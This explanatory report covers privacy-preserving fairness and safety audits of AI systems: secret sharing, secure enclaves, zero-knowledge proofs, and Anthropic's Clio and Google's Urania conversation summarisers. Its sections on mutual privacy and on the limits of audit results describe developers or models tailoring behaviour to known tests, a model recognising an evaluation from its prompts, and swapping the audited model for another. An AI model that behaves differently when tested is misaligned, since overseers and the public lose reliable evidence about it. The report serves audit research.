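where *d* measures how complex the possible patterns are and *s* is the largest number of combinations that the auditor might have to check one by one. If *s* is infinite, choosing queries this way has no advantage over random sampling.

After 1,000 queries on three public datasets, including one with four groups, the method generally estimated the largest gap more accurately than random sampling from each group. The guarantee assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the owner uses. A version for dishonest owners also assumes that they falsify fewer than half of their answers and that similar combinations of people usually get the same answer. In one test where 40% of answers were falsified, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

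The owner has to agree to answer this way, so the method is of little use to an auditor who has access only to a public chatbot or application form. It is better suited to auditing a bank that refuses ordinary queries because a rival could use the answers to copy its model. An answer of 0 doesn't show whether both applicants got a loan or neither did, so the bank reveals less about its model while the auditor can still measure the gap.

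## Computing audit results on data and models that stay hidden

A bank that reports only the differences between applicants' results reveals less about its model, but it still sees every test case the auditor sends. Cryptography and special hardware can hide more by letting two parties calculate a result from data that neither shows the other, such as a lender's decisions and a survey firm's record of applicants' ethnicity.

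### Secure multi-party computation

Suppose the lender knows whom it approved, and a survey firm knows which applicants belong to group B because they told it in confidence. Neither will share its file. Secure multi-party computation allows several parties to calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the data. Many versions use additive secret sharing. In this example, the survey firm would split each label into two numbers and give each number to a different helper.

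The label is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The survey firm gives the first helper a random number from 0 to 99. It gives the second helper whatever number makes the two add up to the label, counting only the last two digits of the sum.

| Applicant | Label | Helper 1's share | Helper 2's share | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 | Approved |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 | Approved |
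| 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 | Refused |
| 4 | 1 | 71 | 30 | Approved |

Each helper adds up its own column and keeps only the last two digits. Helper 1 gets 195 and keeps 95, and helper 2 gets 208 and keeps 8. These add up to 103, and the last two digits show that 3 people are in group B. If the helpers add only the approved rows, they get 90 and 12, which add up to 102, so 2 of the 3 got a loan. Neither helper has learned anyone's label, because a helper who holds 37 can't tell whether the other share is 63 (group A) or 64 (group B).

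The helpers in this example have to know which rows the lender approved, but working systems encrypt the decisions too. Applicants have to trust the helpers not to combine their shares. Someone who sees the totals can also sometimes work out a person's label by subtracting one total from another, so operators set minimum group sizes or add noise.

Adding up shares takes little computation, and the lender runs its model in the ordinary way beforehand, so the model's size hardly matters. Running the model inside the protocol takes far more computation and communication. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training an eight-layer image model this way, with protection against cheating participants, could take up to 5 petabytes of communication and $450,000 in network fees.

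Researchers at Boston University had already used secret sharing to compare pay across employers. According to the Open Data Institute, the method replaced a trusted arbiter, which had been hard to find, and no employer had to reveal its payroll.

### Meta's survey of Instagram users

Austin (2021), in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, announced that Meta would study racial differences on its platforms both by inferring race from surnames and postcodes and by running a survey with multi-party computation. The survey began on Instagram in the United States in July 2022. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes the procedure:

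1. A notice on Instagram sends willing users to an outside survey firm, YouGov, under a random identifier.
2. YouGov records each person's race or ethnicity. Meta knows which user has which identifier but does not see the answers.
3. YouGov splits the answers into shares, sends them to helpers including three American universities, and deletes the originals within 30 days.
4. Meta calculates the figure it wants to compare, such as a classifier's output for each respondent, and sends the helpers these figures in encrypted form.
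5. The helpers add up the figures for a group, add noise and return the encrypted sum.
6. Meta decrypts the sum.

Meta can't find out a user's race unless YouGov or all the helpers break the rules. But the audit is still not independent, because Meta chooses the figures and groups, its own committee approves each analysis, and the helpers can't check that the outputs Meta uploads are the real ones. Meta described the system before the survey answers came in, so its account contains no measured disparities.

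The survey also depends on volunteers, who may differ from other users. Jahangirirad, Kyi and Biega (2026) surveyed 833 people in Europe about such protocols and point out that secure monitoring works only if people are willing to share their data. It is also unclear whether holding a share that reveals nothing by itself counts as access to group labels, which Article 4a of the EU's AI Act denies to other parties.

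### LinkedIn's encrypted race estimates

LinkedIn runs its protocol between two of its own teams. A product team holds the outputs of the AI system, and a testing team holds probabilities of members' race or ethnicity, inferred from surnames and addresses. The company relies mainly on these probabilities because only about 6% of its American members have stated their race or ethnicity, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026).

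To match their files, the teams encrypt each member's identifier with both of their keys. The order of encryption doesn't matter, so a member gets the same code in both files. The testing team joins the rows on these codes and then deletes the codes.

The product team encrypts its outputs with a method that lets others add the hidden numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. Suppose three of the lender's applicants have probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 of belonging to group B, and the lender approved the first and third. The testing team calculates two encrypted totals:

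approvals in group B = 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9

people in group B = 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2

It then multiplies both by the same random number, say 7. The product team decrypts 6.3 and 8.4 and divides them to get an approval rate of 75%, without learning either total.

LinkedIn also replaces about 5% of members' stated answers with a different category before the calculation, which corresponds to an epsilon of 4.5. That is a weak privacy guarantee by itself, and Osoba and colleagues rely mostly on the encryption and on deleting the data afterwards.

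The encryption barely reduced accuracy. On 40,000 artificial rankings with known answers, the encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the correct values. But it made the software at least ten times as laborious to test as comparable single-party software.

LinkedIn has published results for two ranking systems. In one, members of historically marginalised groups were neither over-ranked nor under-ranked in the top six places. In the other, which recommends items to members, recommendation quality did not differ significantly across six racial and ethnic groups.

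The tests behind these results could miss real disparities. The test of the first system combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, because separate comparisons would have needed enough neighbouring pairs for every combination of groups. It could easily have missed a disparity that affected only Native American members. LinkedIn also counts a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. If the intervals are equally wide, the gap must be about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary significance test would require. Members whose race is hard to infer from their names and addresses also push the measured gaps towards zero.

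Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the protocol protects members against a careless or curious team. Outsiders still have to trust the company to run it honestly.

### Statistics from people's own devices

Apple used a different method, federated statistics, to study IDs in Wallet, a feature that lets residents of some American states add an identity card to their iPhones. It wanted to find out whether some groups had more trouble adding their cards. The data stay on each person's device, and analysts who send a question to the devices get back only an aggregate answer. Apple's version adds noise to that answer for differential privacy. A lender could use this method to count approvals by group if applicants' phones stored both their group and the lender's decision.

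Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* reports on two meetings of outside experts about this method. Apple, a partner of the non-profit, supplied the details of the case. The participants wanted companies to test for bias both before and after release, and accepted that this requires some demographic data. But they said that collecting the data privately was not enough to address algorithmic bias, or even all the harms of the collection itself. A company can still put people in the wrong category or use their data in ways they did not expect.

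They also warned that a company's choice of settings can weaken the protection. Apple followed several practices they recommended. It kept data for only 90 days, asked users to opt in, told them plainly what they would share and controlled which questions analysts could ask. According to the chapter *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics*, companies must also consider how they define the problem and who remains excluded. Apple's statistics could not cover people without an iPhone or those who declined to take part.

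Google collects similar statistics from its Gboard keyboard and other products. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes how cryptographic protocols and secure enclaves can each protect individual answers until a system has added them up.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is isolated hardware that runs a program on data its operator can't read, and can prove which program ran. The lender could put its model into one, and the auditor could add test applications with group labels. The enclave would release only the approval rate for each group. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the two sides can trust the result:

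1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise its signature.
2. When the enclave starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software it loads and signs the list. This signed list is called an attestation.
3. The lender and the auditor each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on.
4. If the fingerprints match, each sends its data in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
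5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume it won't collude with the cloud company that runs the machine. They also have to trust all the software inside the enclave, because a flaw in any layer can expose the data. Researchers have found attacks on enclaves, including some that infer secrets from indirect signals.

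The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested an enclave in 2024 using GPT-2, a small, older language model, and five rows of a public set of biology questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in place. As of March 2025, it was still unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025).

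In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, inside an enclave and tested it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
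|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model on the same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Most of the slowdown came from working without a GPU.

### The double-blind trial of a Google model

Some newer GPUs can work as enclaves, which removes most of that delay. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single Nvidia H100 GPU working as an enclave. Google calls the model frontier-class, although it was a small, fast model from the previous year. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's engineers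 rather than a measurement from the trial.

One evaluator, the non-profit AVERI, used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. They covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, which wrote the software that coordinated the test, states in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

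The trial shows that the method works on a commercial model, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than intended. In principle, each side reviews the other's code, and any part that stays secret may use only functions that can't send data out. Google's code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, and the attestation was signed and verified by services belonging to Google, which was both the auditee and the cloud company.

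Trask and colleagues do not publish the scores or the number of prompts. They report that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Larger models will need enclaves that span many GPUs, and the team plans to try these next. They tested for harmful content in this trial, but an auditor could use the same set-up to send the model paired job or loan applications without showing them to the developer.

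### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender runs the calculation itself and proves that it did so correctly. It publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model without revealing it. It then runs the committed model on a file of test applications and publishes the result, such as a 45% approval rate for group B, with a proof. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The method relies only on standard cryptographic assumptions, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer or a group of helpers.

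Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended such proofs to training, so a company can also prove that a particular hidden dataset produced its model. Their method reveals the model's architecture but not its weights. For an image classifier with a few million weights, proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

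An audit for demographic disparity cost an estimated $108, or about 10 cents per image. The test used images of flowers, so it measured the cost of the calculation but not any disparity between groups of people. Checking whether a small film recommender had pushed an item down its rankings cost between $0.42 and $10.59. An audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456.

Computing audit results on hidden models is still impractical when the models are large. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the computation as prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proofs of training are only beginning to scale beyond toy examples.

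However, many systems that decide about loans and benefits are much smaller. A proof about the French benefits model, with its 33 variables, should be practical. Researchers have already built proofs that a decision tree met fairness constraints during training, with both the tree and the data kept secret. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others may want to recheck later, and enclaves when the parties are willing to trust hardware.

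### The case for mutual privacy

In a zero-knowledge audit, the lender usually sees the test applications, because it runs the model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that this is a serious flaw and that most proposals for secure audits protect only the developer. They define the problem with sets. *P* is the information a party wants to keep private, *R* is the information it requires from the other side, *M* is the model's owner and *E* is the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if

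*P*M ∩ *R*E ≠ ∅ and *P*E ∩ *R*M ≠ ∅

For example, the auditor may need the lender's model, which the lender wants to hide. The lender may want to watch the auditor's queries to make sure nobody is copying the model, but then the lender would see the test.

A developer that knows the test can train on it, even by accident, or tailor its system's behaviour to the metric. If the lender knows that the auditor will only compare true positive rates, it can approve everyone in group B during the audit, which gives that group a rate of 100%. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen cars, which contained software that recognised the official emissions test. Some tests also contain dangerous information, for instance about cyberattacks.

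Evaluators currently send most tests through the developer's servers. Some developers promise not to keep the data, but evaluators can't verify that. The creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. To keep test data private, Bucknall and colleagues suggest enclaves, new cryptographic methods or a neutral intermediary who can see everything.

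Bucknall and colleagues also consider two objections to secret evaluations. The first is that the public can't judge the quality of tests it can't see. They propose an accreditation scheme, or secrecy only where the subject requires it. The second is that secrecy limits how much developers, who know their models best, can help. Anthropic said after one outside evaluation that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can share what they know about the model without seeing the test, and that independence is worth some duplicated work.

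Their argument is strongest for tests that evaluators want to reuse. It matters less for an audit of past decisions, because the lender can't change those decisions after learning the question, although it could still tamper with the records. Even when a test is hidden from the developer, the model may still recognise it from the prompts.

### What a correct result can miss

Cryptography guarantees only the specific result that an audit computes. A proof that the lender approves 45% of group B would be valid even if one community within the group had a much lower approval rate. An auditor who suspected this could request a finer breakdown, but the parties would have to agree to it, and each extra breakdown reveals more about the people in small groups.

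The inputs may also be unrepresentative. A commitment stops the lender from changing its file later but does not show that the file was complete. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against manipulated data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid certificate may not hold on fresh data if the developer knew the test data in advance, so auditors need new, independent data.

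Honest operators have this problem too. LinkedIn has to exclude members outside the United States from its audit because its race estimates rely on the American census, and residents of some states because of local privacy laws. In its test of item recommendations, every group's quality score was below 80% of the score for the full test data, so the audited members were evidently not typical of the system's users.

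Enclaves and proofs can do more to address the risk that a company tests one model and deploys another. Without them, an auditor needs to see the model's scores or hidden layers to detect swapped answers, as simulations by Goyal and colleagues showed. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the deployed model also runs in an enclave, and each reply includes evidence that it came from the audited model. A lender with a small model could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision.

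Both methods require the company to change its live service as well as cooperate with the audit. They also cover only the model. If staff override its recommendations, or the lender changes the score needed for approval outside the certified program, applicants' results may differ from those in the audit. The deployed model may also differ from the audited one. Schnabl and colleagues allow a company to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, but in their tests the two differed by 7.5 percentage points in accuracy.

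Exploratory work is the hardest to do this way, because an auditor who sees only totals can't notice an odd case and follow it up. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a training dataset contains a particular item. This may settle a copyright question, but it is a poor way to search for harmful material that nobody has described yet.

How much an auditor can explore depends on the audit's design. AVERI's staff could read Gemini's replies, so they could have spotted an unexpected kind of failure and written new prompts about it. LinkedIn's testers see only group statistics, and would need approval for a new measurement to find out why a gap between groups exists. Hidden computation is therefore best for repeating a known measurement, such as group B's approval rate every quarter, after someone with access to individual cases has worked out what to measure.

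## Finding harms in private conversations through automated summaries

Chatbot auditors often don't know in advance which harm to measure, because people ask chatbots about anything, whereas a lender makes one kind of decision. The records that would show what went wrong are conversations about subjects such as illness, debt and marriage. Few users would want a stranger to read their conversations, and no team could read the millions of messages that arrive each day. Some AI companies therefore have a model read the conversations and show analysts only what many conversations have in common. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built for its Claude models and now calls Anthropic Insights.

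### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the following steps:

1. An analyst writes questions, such as what task the user wants help with. Claude answers them for every conversation in a random sample and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. If a question has fixed answers, such as yes or no, the software simply counts them.
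3. The software drops every cluster that has fewer than a minimum number of conversations or of different accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude screens the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

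Suppose a user pastes in a letter refusing disability benefits that includes a name and diagnosis. Claude might record that the user wanted help appealing a benefits decision. The analyst would see only a cluster with a title like "Help with benefit appeals" and the number of conversations in it.

Clio can reveal uses that nobody expected, because the analyst only has to choose the question, without guessing the answers. It is also cheap to run; Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

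### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To check the clusters against known topics, the developers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. On a second set about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations. Whatever the cause, Clio was less accurate on the topics that matter most to an auditor looking for harm.

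Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian, so Clio made about 1.6 times as many errors in Georgian as in English. The real difference could be larger, because Claude wrote the Georgian test conversations and may misread real users' slang and spelling more often.

Human reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. When summarizing long conversations about several subjects, Claude sometimes left some out and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

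For the privacy check, a model rated material from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, for details that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, counted as acceptable. About 10% of raw conversations scored below 3, compared with 1.5% of individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The rating model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The check measured how much private information gets through by accident, not how much someone could extract on purpose.

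### What Clio found about misuse

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. In one case, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. Clio also exposed a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

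Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag conversations for breaking the rules. For each cluster, they compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how concerning Claude rated them. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal details, and discussions of combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material. The comparison depends on Claude's ratings being correct, but these agreed only imperfectly with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.84 on 200 conversations).

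For enforcement, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy screen, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The company can therefore investigate a pattern that involves only five people. Outside researchers get only results produced with the protections on.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Until 2026, only Anthropic could query Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The groups came from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, whose staff now also work inside Anthropic. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026.

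Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and redacted or removed some. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the exact shares:

| Group | Product | Subject of the study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | How people divide work between themselves and Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
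| Oxford | Claude.ai | How users feel, and how that relates to Claude's behaviour | 3.33%, not counting one question dropped entirely | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, a programming tool | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Some clusters described violations of Anthropic's rules. Staff shared most of these with the researchers but withheld the ones that explained how users had got around safeguards, giving a brief reason for each redaction. Anthropic later published the same outputs for anyone to analyse.

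The contracts let Anthropic review the studies for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The groups were otherwise free to publish whatever they found. Anthropic had more control before the results existed, because it chose the partners, helped them phrase their questions, and ran the analysis itself. It says its advice on phrasing was technical and that it did not consider whether the findings would make the company look good.

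The sample excluded Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own products. For Claude Code, it included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic improve its models with their data. The pilot therefore misses people whom a business assesses using Claude through the API, such as a lender's loan applicants.

The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Users were most likely to bring such work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. An auditor can learn from this where bad advice could do serious damage, but not how often the advice was bad. None of the early results that Anthropic summarises compares one subgroup of users with another.

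### Errors that nobody can check against the text

Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. With ordinary data, a researcher could check this by reading a few dozen conversations. Neither the researchers nor Anthropic's staff could read these conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch.

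Anthropic's teams deal with this by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

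Asking a question that requires an answer for every conversation can produce false findings. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a fault even when there was none. If 1% of 250,000 conversations contained real mistakes, the analyst would receive 250,000 reported faults, of which 2,500 were real. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

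Automated summaries help find common harms more than rare ones. Suppose that 25 of 250,000 conversations contain a certain harm, and Claude recognises all of them but also wrongly reports the harm in 0.1% of the others. It then flags about 275 conversations, and only 9% of them contain the harm.

The descriptions also tend to overstate harm. Clio's instructions slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name an issue when asked to look for harm. Clio can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. It also notes that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to the topic of a conversation. The developers did not validate Claude's judgements of its own behaviour or of users' feelings, so researchers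 studying flattery or frustration can't cite the 94% figure.

Cluster sizes are unreliable too, because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If a user planning a holiday asks in passing whether two medicines are safe together and gets a dangerous answer, Clio may file the whole conversation under travel. Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed categories for counting, and using open-ended clusters only to understand what each category contains.

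In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic checked Claude's labels against records the software keeps automatically. More than 90% of the sessions Claude labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is a good way to detect errors without reading anyone's conversation, but it requires an independent record of what happened, which rarely exists for bad medical advice.

### Minimum cluster sizes and rare harms

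Even a perfectly worded question can't reveal a harm whose cluster is too small to release. Anthropic does not give the pilot's minimums in its appendix. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases, so the cluster would be withheld. To have a 95% chance of at least 50 cases, the analyst would need about 630,000 conversations. The computing would cost only about $300 at the developers' 2024 estimate.

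A minimum cluster size hides more of what happens to small groups than to large ones, even when both face the same risk. The next table shows this for a hypothetical harm that affects 1% of conversations in every language, with a separate cluster for each language.

| Language's share of all conversations | Conversations in the sample | Harmful conversations | Minimum of 50 | Minimum of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
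| 60% | 150,000 | 1,500 | Reported | Reported |
| 5% | 12,500 | 125 | Reported | Dropped |
| 1% | 2,500 | 25 | Dropped | Dropped |

With a minimum of 50, the harm would have to be at least twice as common among speakers of the smallest language before an analyst could expect to see it. With a minimum of 200, it would have to be eight times as common.

In practice, if Claude describes the same harm in different words, the software may split 125 cases into three clusters, each below the minimum size. Anthropic merges some undersized clusters with others, so the cases may be kept, but in a cluster that is mostly about something else. The minimum applies to accounts as well, so 60 harmful conversations with the same ten people would not be enough.

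Harms this rare do occur. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, which is too few for a precise rate, since the expected number in a sample of that size could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12. Anthropic had written rules that defined what to look for. If nobody had thought of the problem beforehand, an open-ended search would have had to find it as a cluster of five conversations, far below a minimum cluster size of 50.

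Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a pattern is absent.

Anthropic says the minimums help to prevent privacy harms such as disclosing something about a small, identifiable group, for example the members of one local congregation. Patterns among millions of people, such as some users looking for work, do not count as a privacy harm. The distinction is reasonable, but an auditor who wanted to know whether Claude gave that congregation worse advice would need the kind of information that the minimums are meant to withhold.

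Anthropic gave the pilot's clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users or cause any of the other listed harms. They did not succeed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not consider this a breach, since the link revealed nothing about any person or organisation. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies and to generate descriptions that keep less of the original wording.

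An analyst can recover some of the lost detail by searching within a group. Clio can use a yes-or-no question to select conversations before it clusters them. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US elections to find conversations about politics. If the analyst drew all 250,000 conversations from the smallest language in the table, a harm that affected 1% of them would produce 2,500 cases. This works only if the group has enough conversations and Claude can recognise it from the text. Language is easy to recognise, but Claude can recognise a disability only when the user mentions it, and people who mention one may ask for different things from people who don't. Studying a narrower group also brings the study closer to the disclosure that the minimums are meant to prevent.

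### The dispute over Clio's privacy protections

In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz extracted private medical facts from artificial conversations in a local copy of Clio. When they reported this to Anthropic, the company acknowledged the overall risk, questioned how feasible such an attack would be, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter limits on access. In the appendix published that August, Anthropic describes such attacks as possible but so difficult that the effort would far outweigh the reward.

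Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial College audit does not rule out their attack, because the auditors did not consider an attacker with the same abilities and aims. They argue that an audit is most informative when the auditors assume a stronger attacker than seems practical at the time, and that publishing results from outside studies gives attackers more opportunity and motive. They do not expect filters to be enough without a formal privacy guarantee.

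The experiment does not show that anyone has obtained a real user's secrets. Kairouz also works at Google and helped create two rival systems that offer formal guarantees. But the criticism of the audit seems fair, because the Imperial College team tried to identify people from descriptions that Anthropic had already produced and reviewed. That test can't show how the system would behave if someone tampered with it.

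### Formal privacy in Google's Urania

The first of those systems is Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, designed to satisfy differential privacy from start to finish. Clio relies on a model to leave out private details, whereas Urania limits what any single conversation can contribute:

1. The software groups conversations around cluster centres that it has calculated with added noise.
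2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
4. The software counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

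Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared the results with those of a simplified version of Clio. The table shows how many of the simplified version's topics also appeared in Urania's results.

| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keywords | Topics retained |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
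| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest. The first step up in strictness removed only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. Rare topics are the most likely candidates, because a few dozen conversations have little influence on where the software places a cluster's centre.

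The loss of topics is easy to overlook. When a model compared pairs of descriptions of the same conversation, it chose Urania's over the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time, even at the strictest setting. Urania described the remaining topics adequately, but the test could not account for the topics that had vanished.

Even the strictest setting has a total epsilon of 4, not counting the keyword list, so one conversation can make a result up to about 55 times as likely. The guarantee also covers single conversations rather than whole users, so for someone who discussed the same illness in ten conversations, the effective epsilon is ten times as large.

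Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini, Google's chatbot. The total epsilon was at most 0.04.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues could apply such strict privacy protections because they described very large groups. Their roughly 800 clusters averaged about 2,600 conversations each, and they excluded any with fewer than 50. Even so, the noise prevented them from precisely comparing the wording people used for different purposes. For viral images, they also kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs. That was sensible in a study of popular uses, but an auditor who filtered clusters this way would discard any harm that those sources had not yet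 covered.

### Asking set questions with SHIP

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions the analyst wrote in advance, such as which symptoms users report and which tests doctors suggest for each. A model identifies the attributes these questions require, here symptoms and tests, and SHIP builds a tree of categories for each attribute. Some categories come from the conversations, and a model adds others from general knowledge to fill the gaps. SHIP then classifies every conversation and releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the classified data. It makes the table with AIM, one of the generators that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested for audits.

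The added categories are needed because rare ones seldom survive the noise. SHIP keeps a category that it found in the conversations only if its noisy count exceeds

1 + σ × *z*

where σ is the amount of noise and *z* depends on how small a chance of failure the analyst accepts. Every attribute and every level of the tree takes an equal share of the privacy budget, and σ grows with the square root of the number of shares. With five attributes and three levels there are 15 shares, which makes σ about 3.9 times as large. A category that would have needed 20 conversations then needs about 75.

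A model answered factual questions about two sets of conversations, WildChat and the artificial SynChat, using only what each system had released. The table compares the systems by the share of correct answers.

| Epsilon | Urania, WildChat | SHIP, WildChat | Urania, SynChat | SHIP, SynChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 63% | 3% | 71% |
| 5 | 7% | 53% | 20% | 72% |
| 10 | 7% | 59% | 23% | 67% |

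On broader questions about SynChat at an epsilon of 1, 65% of the statements the model derived from Urania's results were correct, but they covered only 18% of the findings in the full data. An auditor relying on those results would have drawn wrong conclusions about a third of the time and missed most of the findings.

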